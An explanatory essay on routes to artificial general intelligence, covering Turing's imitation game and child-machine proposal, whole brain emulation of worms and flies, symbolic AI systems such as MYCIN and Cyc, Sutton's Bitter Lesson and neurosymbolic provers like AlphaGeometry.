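# Routes to Artificial General Intelligence and the Turing Test as a Measure of Progress

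## What general intelligence means, and two senses of imitating humans

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that do one thing well. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players of the board game Go, four games to one. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), experts had expected this to take at least another ten years. But AlphaGo could not play chess or explain the rules of Go. The ambition to build something broader is older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields".

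Most people who use the term would accept the rough definition, but they disagree about how to make it exact. Turing's phrase leaves out physical tasks, while other researchers want a machine that can see and move about. Matching a typical adult at most tasks is also much easier than matching the best specialist at each. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people do unpaid. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on the percentage of skilled adults a system outperforms. Researchers also disagree about whether to count what a machine can already do or how quickly it learns something new.

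An older disagreement about what intelligence is underlies these choices. In *What Are Intelligence?*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Davis (1998) observed that researchers in the field seem at odds partly because they start from different and sometimes inconsistent assumptions. Meaningness' essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* traces the same difficulty to the field's borrowing its criteria from science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle. There is no common scale for comparing a theorem with a working product or a good show. So two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI.

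Many of the systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a program built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the output to the units that follow. The weights determine what the network does, and they are set by training rather than by hand. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network often gives good answers to examples that were not used in training. To compare systems, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions and an answer key. Benchmarks are an awkward fit for AGI because somebody has to choose the tasks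 in advance, and general ability includes ability at tasks that nobody thought to choose.

### Copying a brain and copying a person

People are the only working example of human-level general intelligence, so imitating them is an obvious way to begin. "Imitating" can mean two different things. An engineer might copy how the brain works. The furthest version of this is brain emulation, which simulates a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Or the engineer might copy how people behave, regardless of what internal process produces the behaviour.

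Either project could succeed without the other. A faithful simulation of a mouse's brain would succeed at copying a brain, but it wouldn't behave like a person. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, can write very much like a person, although its workings only loosely resemble a brain's.

Turing thought that similarities of mechanism easily mislead. People in his day made much of the fact that computers and nervous systems both run on electricity, but he pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a digital computer designed in the nineteenth century, was entirely mechanical. He concluded that electricity could not matter to the theory, and that anyone who wanted real similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

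Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* places both projects in a wider scheme of four research aims, based on two distinctions. The first is whether researchers care about thought or behaviour. The second is whether they measure success against human performance or against rationality, which roughly means doing the right thing.

| | By the standard of people | By the standard of rationality |
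|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Reproduce the way people think. Brain emulation belongs here. | Reason by correct rules, as in logic. |
| Acting | Behave as a person would. The Turing test belongs here. | Choose the action with the best expected outcome. |

Building a machine that thinks humanly normally requires a theory of how people think, which researchers develop from introspection, psychological experiments and brain imaging. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked this way around 1961 with their General Problem Solver. Besides checking its answers, they compared the order and timing of its steps with those of human subjects working on the same problems. Brain emulation is an extreme version of this approach, and an unusual one because it is meant to work without such a theory. A good enough copy of the brain tissue should think, and therefore act, as the original did, whether or not anybody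 understands why.

The aim of thinking rationally goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. By 1965, programs could in principle solve any solvable problem stated in logical notation. But logic in its usual form requires certain knowledge, and nobody knows the rules of politics or war as they know the rules of chess. Probability theory solves much of this problem by allowing reasoning under uncertainty. Correct conclusions still don't produce action by themselves, so the aim of acting rationally is broader. It requires an agent to act to get the best outcome it can expect, by inference or any other means. Someone who snatches a hand from a hot stove acts rationally without inferring anything. Russell and Norvig report that this aim has prevailed for most of the field's history, partly because its standard can be defined exactly in mathematics, though no machine can compute the perfectly rational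 action in a complicated world.

The Turing test is the best-known attempt to give "acting humanly" a precise meaning. A judge, communicating only by text, tries to tell a machine from a person. Turing began with a party game in which a man and a woman, out of sight, answer typed questions and the man tries to pass for the woman. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, count three versions in his writings: a 1948 version restricted to chess, the three-player game of 1950, and a 1952 version in which a jury questions a single contestant. Turing meant the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss. He granted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was so different from what a person does that the machine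 could fail the test. He called this objection very strong, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play the game well.

### The routes Turing listed

The test does not specify how to build the machine. Turing's own ideas about this were broader than his reputation as the inventor of the imitation game suggests.

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing proposed that intellectual activity consists mainly of search, and described three kinds. In intellectual search, a brain looks for a combination with a particular property, as a mathematician looks for a proof. Evolutionary search works through combinations of genes, with survival as the criterion. Cultural search is carried out by the whole community. A person in isolation develops little intellectual power. People spend about twenty years absorbing other people's techniques, and then perhaps add a discovery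 or two for others to absorb.

Two years later Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience, and he suggested programming only the initial state, a child's mind, and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that a programmer could write something like it without much difficulty.

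Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so he proposed building one, teaching it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. In his comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness need not wait for a random mutation to fix it.

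The teacher could use rewards, which make the events just before them more likely to recur, and punishments, which make them less likely. Turing had tried this on a small machine, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noted that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of them given. The machine would therefore need another channel, such as a symbolic language in which it could take orders. He considered building in a complete system of logical inference, so that a machine which had stored "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true" would start on its homework. He also recommended including a random element, because he saw learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher.

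Turing suggested two ways to begin teaching a machine. One was to start with a very abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought that people should try both. The history in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) explains why he paired them. Until the middle of 1949, Turing was content with chess as a first testbed for machine intelligence. Two critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, then dismissed chess as merely rule-bound and demanded that a machine master human language.

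The child machine does not fit neatly into either sense of imitation. Turing wanted to copy the process that produces adults, rather than copy an adult brain or program adult behaviour directly, and he felt free to change that process wherever engineering offered a short cut.

### Birds and aircraft

The most familiar argument against imitating people in either sense is an analogy with the history of flight. Russell and Norvig write that artificial flight succeeded when engineers stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They add that no aeronautics textbook defines the field's goal as deceiving pigeons. They use the comparison to explain why AI researchers have put so little effort into passing the Turing test and prefer to study the principles of intelligence.

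*Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 paper by the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, gives a fuller version of the comparison with flight. Hayes and Ford concede that when almost nobody understood flight, it made sense to copy as much of the bird as possible, if only to find out which parts mattered. On their account, progress came when the Wright brothers separated the problems of power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and pitch and yaw control, and solved them one at a time with unbirdlike devices such as box kites and launch catapults. Aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubt that one will ever land on a branch. An aircraft would therefore fail a Turing test for flight, though nobody considers this a defect.

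According to Science News' *Mind-Expanding Machines*, Ford later argued that modelling computers on human thought processes may be too hard a way to find the principles of intelligence, just as modelling aircraft on bird wings had been too hard a way to find those of aerodynamics. This argument goes beyond the complaint about the Turing test because it counts against copying the mechanism as well as the behaviour, and it needs separate support.

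History only partly supports the claim that the pioneers of flight stopped imitating birds. They studied birds closely and took what they could use. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, based his wings and tails on bird anatomy, as Hayes and Ford themselves note, and in 1889 he published *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute in May 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built wings that twisted. The aeronautical engineers McMasters and Cummings (2004) describe how their discipline drew on natural models until the Wrights succeeded, then turned away from them in pursuit of speed, range and altitude beyond what muscles and flapping wings could provide.

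Neural networks also borrowed loosely from nature. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple units that fire when their combined inputs cross a threshold. Later designers kept the units and the connections but dropped nearly everything else about the living cell. The borrowing proved useful, but a closer copy might not work better, as the example of aircraft suggests.

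The analogy with flight is weaker on measurement. Anyone at Kitty Hawk, whatever their training, could see whether the Wrights' machine had left the ground, and a flight's duration and distance could be measured with a stopwatch and a tape measure. Lift is a force that engineers can measure without reference to birds. Intelligence has no agreed equivalent. Gonçalves quotes Turing's 1948 report, which says that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, so an observer who has worked out a machine's rules may see no intelligence where another still does.

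Ford (2019) suggested that computation is perhaps the air that lifts the wings of thought. That would provide a theory of how thought works, but not a way to measure a given machine's intelligence. Rational action comes closer to supplying the missing measure, because one can score an agent by how well it achieves an objective. However, someone has to specify the objective first. The rules of chess supply one, but driving has no simple objective, since a car that aimed only for safety would stay parked.

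Hayes and Ford are untroubled by this, since they would gladly give up the general machine for specialised ones that mow lawns and prepare tax returns, which their owners can judge by the job each does. Their advice seems right for that purpose, but it is less useful to someone who wants AGI. The Wrights had a short list of problems and knew when they had solved the last one, whereas the list of things people can do with their minds has no obvious end.

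## Copying the brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for emulating a human brain, and later researchers have kept its definitions. It distinguishes emulation from simulation. Suppose a system in state x(t) receives an input I and moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A simulation only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs and starting state. An emulation must also follow the same rule f, though its states may be labelled differently. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would match the original from second to second. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the copy stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

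*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could pick up the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

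### From tissue to a running model

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain, so researchers have to record its activity while the animal is alive. They insert electrodes or use fluorescent molecules that brighten when a neuron (nerve cell) is active. These recordings help set the model's parameters, and researchers can later test the model against other recordings from the same animal.

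After death, technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. The images are detailed enough to show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. Proofreading the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain took 33 person-years, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026).

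Mapping a brain produces a wiring diagram, or connectome. It can be written as a matrix A, in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. A minus sign can mark connections that make the receiving neuron less likely to fire.

The modeller must then decide how each neuron and synapse behaves. A popular simplification is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a single voltage V that obeys

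τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + input.

Inputs raise or lower the voltage V, and between inputs it leaks back towards its resting value at a speed set by τ. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, V resets, and every downstream neuron receives an input whose size depends on the strength of the connection. More detailed models split each neuron into compartments and track its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane.

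In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues applied the simple version to the whole fly brain. As Mineault describes it, they gave every neuron identical parameters and set each connection's strength to its synapse count times a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Even in this crude model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons drove neurons involved in feeding. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that whole-brain fly models have successfully predicted neural responses in feeding and grooming.

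The last step is to compare the model with the animal. Researchers can test the model against recordings that they did not use to build it, or connect it to a simulated body and watch what it does. They can also silence the same neuron in the model and the animal and check whether the effects match. A lack of data limits these comparisons, so a model could have errors that researchers cannot detect. Nobody has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. The best coverage is about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, and the methods used are usually too slow to catch single spikes.

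### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The number of synapses between two neurons does not determine how strongly or how quickly one affects the other. Electron microscopy shows shapes well but reveals little chemistry, so the modeller often has to guess which transmitters a neuron releases and which receptors and ion channels it has. A single scan also cannot show how the connections change as the animal learns.

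Research on *C. elegans* suggests that these gaps matter. The worm has about 300 neurons, and John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986 after about fifteen years of work. Nobody has yet emulated it fully. One of the most advanced attempts, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 of the neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on worm neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons also influence one another through molecules released outside synapses, which the wiring map does not show. Some of the connections it does show may not matter much, since as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex.

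Mineault gives reasons to be more optimistic about flies. One group of neurons in the fly's brain forms a physical ring that works as a compass, wired so that activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. Fly brains also differ little from one another, and their wiring explains much of what they do. Learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. The fly is therefore a good place to start, but success there would be weaker evidence about mice or people than it might seem.

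### How much detail, and how much computing

A copy doesn't need every detail if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A program that emulates an old computer can ignore the movements of electrons, because only the bits affect the result. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies alter large ones, so nobody can predict the whole without modelling the small scale. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if the brain resembles the fluid at every scale.

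The roadmap listed eleven possible levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the invited experts guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. The roadmap then estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at each level, and the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy it. The later dates are based on processing power per dollar growing tenfold every 6.4 years, the rate for ordinary computers, and the earlier dates on tenfold growth every 3.7 years, the rate for supercomputers.

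| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also ion channels and voltages within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
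| 6 | Also concentrations of transmitters and other chemicals | 1 million | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 310 trillion | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

The level 5 figure comes from dividing the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments, allowing 1,000 operations for each, and updating them 10,000 times a second. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if this level of detail is enough, emulating a human brain should be possible before mid-century.

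The earlier dates were too optimistic even about hardware. In 2022, Frontier became the first supercomputer in the public rankings to exceed 10^18 operations a second, and it cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of simplified neurons on large clusters have approached the scale of a human brain, and that memory and the links between processors now limit such work more than processing power does. Nobody has a human wiring diagram to load into these simulations, so they test the computers and do not copy any person's brain.

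### From a fly to a person

The fruit fly is the largest adult animal with a completely mapped brain. The map of a female's brain published in 2024 has about 140,000 neurons. In September 2026 a second team published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts the total at more than 166,000 neurons. The nerve cord is useful to modellers because it carries the signals that move the body.

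Researchers have so far mapped only small samples of mammalian brains. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, containing some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which people have fully proofread 104.

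Some companies claim to be further along. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon's published brain model was based on the one by Shiu and colleagues, and Eon had not released the new part, which connects the model to the body. Eon also said it planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

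After the male map came out, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the fly's wiring. The creator of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it was overtrained on one track and failed on others. Other hobbyists trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, so the behavior may come from the controller rather than the connectome. A simple check would be to scramble the wiring and see whether the fly still plays.

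A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026), a Russian news report on the male fly map. That is roughly 610,000 times as many as the female fly's brain has. At the rate of the first fly map, proofreading them would take about 20 million person-years. Better software is quickly reducing this work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images alone would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

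### Borrowing from the brain

Most "brain-inspired" AI does not emulate a brain. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s, and today's language models are distant descendants of it. Such networks are easiest to tell from emulations by the source of their connection strengths. An emulation takes them from measurements of an animal, while an artificial network develops them through training, usually starting from random values.

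Researchers also borrow larger features of the brain, keeping only what improves performance. Studies of the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an entire image. Yann LeCun's proposed architecture for machines that learn to predict the world is loosely modelled on the brain.

Neuromorphic chips are modeled partly on the brain's hardware. An ordinary processor keeps its memory apart from its arithmetic units and uses much of its energy moving data between them. A neuromorphic chip, such as IBM's TrueNorth or Intel's Loihi, stores connection strengths next to the circuits that use them. Its artificial neurons communicate by spikes, and circuits that receive no spikes do little and use little power. This design can save a great deal of energy on suitable tasks, but engineers still have to work out what connections to put on the chip. They could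 use it to run an emulation or an ordinary trained network. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation research to feed into later neuromorphic designs.

### Whether AGI needs a copy

The best argument for emulation is that human brains already have general intelligence, so a sufficiently accurate copy of one would have it too. Engineers copying a brain would not have to guess which methods produce general intelligence, as they would on every other route to AGI, but they would still need to know how the brain's parts behave and interact. Sandberg and Bostrom also pointed out that emulation has a well-defined goal, while AI has no clear metric of how far it is from success. An emulation can be judged against the original brain. At one of the higher levels of success on their list, the copy would pass a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original person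 cannot tell which of the two is answering.

The brain also learns from relatively little data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a teenager in Florida, who can get a driving licence after 50 supervised hours (1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour), with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the teenager has also had some sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, with a brain already shaped by evolution, and Waymo's system did not need all 200 million miles to learn to drive. But the gap is still large enough to suggest that brains use methods of learning that engineers have not found. An emulation would use the same methods, provided that it copied the way synapses change.

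The brain's low power use is a weaker reason to emulate it. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts. The Frontier supercomputer draws about 20 megawatts, a million times as much, to reach the speed that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for level 4, and level 5 would need ten thousand times more operations. Newer chips are more efficient, but the brain's efficiency comes from its tissue, so an emulation running on a conventional computer would not share it. People who want that efficiency have more reason to work on neuromorphic hardware.

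However, much of the brain's detail may be unnecessary for intelligence, as feathers are for flight. Neurons have to grow, feed and repair themselves, and evolution could only modify what already existed. Researchers who understood the principles of intelligence could leave most of this detail out, but without that understanding they would have to copy all of it, which would take enormous effort. Some principles have been found without copying the brain. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, for example, developed a method of learning from reward before neuroscientists recognised it in the brain's dopamine system. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher quoted by Transformer, also doubts that people are better than machines at learning in general. They may just be better at learning skills that matter in the human world, such as recognising faces, which don't help with predicting how a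 protein folds.

Other methods have also advanced faster than emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in 2008 that AI might overtake it. Since then, emulation has reached partial models of worms and flies, while language models have gone from producing barely coherent text to writing working software. AI has had far more resources, since companies spend billions on it, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. More money would help, but Zanichelli and colleagues also want validated emulations of the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fly to justify the large investments that a mammal would require. The field has had the worm's wiring diagram for nearly forty years and has not yet finished emulating the animal.

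## Reasoning with explicit symbols

For the first few decades of AI research, the leading approach was symbolic AI, which tried to write down the brain's reasoning without modeling its tissue. A symbolic program applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. A symbol might stand for a battery, a disease or a chess piece, and a rule specifies what follows when certain symbols occur together. Anyone who can read the rules can check how the program reached its answer.

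In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which states that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions, and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the machine affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the machine can carry out much as a computer runs a stored program.

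"Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, would prove on analysis to be a symbol system. Sufficiency is the safer claim. A symbol system is a universal computer, so with enough memory and time it can run any program, even a simulated neural network. If some program can be generally intelligent, a symbol system can be too. Necessity is harder to defend because a neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, and nobody assigns meanings to individual weights. If such a network reached general intelligence, defenders of the hypothesis would have to find symbols somewhere in its workings. Newell and Simon called the hypothesis empirical and granted that it could be false. Part of their evidence was the lack of a specific rival theory, but such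 theories now exist.

### A chain of rules

Suppose a French courier wants a program to decide which parcels need a dangerous-goods declaration. The program has two facts about one parcel: it contains a lithium battery, and its address is in Norway. It also has three (invented) rules:

1. If a parcel contains a lithium battery, it contains dangerous goods.
2. If a parcel's address is in Norway, it is going abroad.
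3. If a parcel contains dangerous goods and is going abroad, it needs a declaration.

The goal is to show that the parcel needs a declaration. The program looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 3, which replaces the goal with two smaller ones, showing that the parcel contains dangerous goods and that it is going abroad. Rule 1 reduces the first to showing that the parcel contains a lithium battery, and rule 2 reduces the second to showing that the address is in Norway. Both are known facts, so the parcel needs a declaration. Working from the goal back to the facts is called backward chaining. A program can also chain forward, applying every rule that fits the facts until it reaches the goal.

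Only one rule fits each goal here, so the program cannot pick the wrong one. In a larger system, many rules might fit. If B rules fit at every step and the chain is D steps long, there are B^D possible chains. With ten rules at each step, there are a million possible six-step chains and 10^20 possible twenty-step chains. A computer testing a billion chains a second would need about 3,000 years to try all the twenty-step chains.

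Newell and Simon thought that the main task of intelligence was to avoid this explosion. They described two heuristics, or rules of thumb. Best-first search continues from whichever partial solution looks closest to the goal. Means-ends analysis compares the current situation with the goal and picks an action that reduces the difference. To solve AX + B = CX + D, for example, a program can detect the unwanted CX on the right, subtract it from both sides, and continue in this way without a false start. Newell and Simon noted that chess programs sometimes examined a million branches, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. They concluded that computing power was a poor substitute for knowing which branches to examine.

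### Writing the knowledge down

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford tried to supply that knowledge for one branch of medicine by building MYCIN, an expert system. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, separate from the general procedure that chains them together. MYCIN's several hundred rules covered bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. The program worked backward from possible diagnoses and prompted the doctor for any fact it needed that no rule could provide.

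Medical rules are rarely certain, so each one carried a number called a certainty factor. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their 1984 book on the project, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe relate it to the formula

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

which gives the share of the remaining doubt about a hypothesis h that the evidence e removes. Evidence that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 removes half the doubt, so its factor is 0.5. When two rules with positive factors x and y supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x). Two weak rules with factors of 0.1 gave 0.19, just short of the 0.2 that the program required before it considered a possibility further. Buchanan and Shortliffe admit that their attempt to justify these numbers by probability theory was flawed, partly because the numbers mixed the likelihood of an infection with the danger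 of leaving it untreated. In practice this mattered little, since MYCIN's conclusions did not depend on the exact values.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, two less senior doctors and a medical student. Eight outside experts then rated the prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer. They judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5 per cent for the specialists and 30 per cent for the student. Ten cases is a small sample, and the best specialist scored 62.5 per cent, so the result is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them.

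Nevertheless, no hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, gives mostly mundane reasons. A consultation could take half an hour or more, and doctors had to type in laboratory results that were already on other computers in the building. Work on the program stopped in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of its knowledge outdated.

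The rules were also brittle. They worked well on the cases their writers had in mind but could fail absurdly on others. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, yet it accepted a sample of amniotic fluid that the computer scientist John McCarthy mischievously entered as coming from a man. A doctor would have spotted the mistake from general knowledge that nobody had thought to write down. Even within medicine, writing the rules was slow. Experts found it hard to put what they knew into rules, disagreed with one another, and needed trained engineers to translate for them. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that the field had come to see this work as the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems.

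Douglas Lenat set out to write down the general knowledge too, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what it contained: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such things out because every reader knows them. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat predicted that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would learn by reading and running its own experiments.

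Cyc could draw sensible conclusions. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes how a program can start from the statements that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, and that seeing someone you love makes you smile, and infer that seeing your daughter would make you smile. Cyc also had commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other.

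But common sense is full of exceptions. Some people don't love their children, and neighbours at work may never speak. Each exception needs another rule, which may have exceptions of its own. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, with no evidence of general intelligence. At under $7 a rule, the cost of each one was not the problem. The rules never became complete enough for the system to take over the work. Liu adds that Lenat's company was secretive, so outsiders had little chance to test what Cyc could do. Some researchers think better of it. Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whom Marcus quotes in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, considers Cyc the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can capture significant portions of common sense.

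Other researchers concentrated on how a system thinks rather than what it knows. They designed cognitive architectures, each a fixed set of memories and procedures meant to serve for every task. In Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, some rules propose actions and others choose among them. If the rules cannot settle the choice, Soar sets a subgoal of resolving the impasse and stores the solution as a new rule, so it doesn't have to work it out again. People still have to supply the initial rules.

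### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known objection to all this work is Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues from the field's history that building human knowledge into AI helps in the short run and satisfies the researcher, but eventually holds back progress. He reasons that computing keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it outperform the others in the long run.

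Sutton's first example is chess, where the computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which Newell and Simon had thought unpromising. About twenty years later, Go programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves overtook those built on human expertise. Similarly, in a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that let a machine discover this complexity for itself.

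This is a fair verdict on Cyc, but it is less clear that it applies to symbolic reasoning in general. Search is one of the two methods that Sutton says can use almost unlimited computing power, and the winning chess computer searched explicit positions using explicit rules. Formal checking, in which a program verifies every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, is also a general method. The same small checker works for algebra and geometry, and a faster computer can use it to test more attempted proofs. The rules of chess and logic are human knowledge too, but people can write them down completely, which they could never do with common sense.

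Sutton said in 2025 that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", Scientific American reports. The strength of this objection depends largely on what is manually crafted. Stockfish, the best chess program at the time, combined a neural network that evaluates positions with a symbolic tree of legal moves. The tree contains no advice on how to play well, so learning could replace little of it, whereas it could replace more of a hand-written theory of good play.

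### Networks that propose and programs that check

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with a symbolic reasoner or checker. Mathematics suits them well because a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, proves geometry theorems using a language model and a deduction engine. The engine applies the rules of geometry to a diagram until it proves the theorem or runs out of new conclusions. If it runs out, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as a point or a line, and the engine runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC has equal angles at B and C, the model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so the engine can deduce that the angles are equal. An unhelpful addition wastes time but cannot produce a false proof,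 because only the engine draws conclusions.

DeepMind trained the model without any human proofs. A program generated 100 million training examples by drawing random diagrams, running the deduction engine on them, and tracing each conclusion back to what it depended on. Some proofs needed a point that the theorem's statement did not mention, and from these the model could learn when to add one. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The best earlier program solved ten, and the average gold medallist solved about 26.

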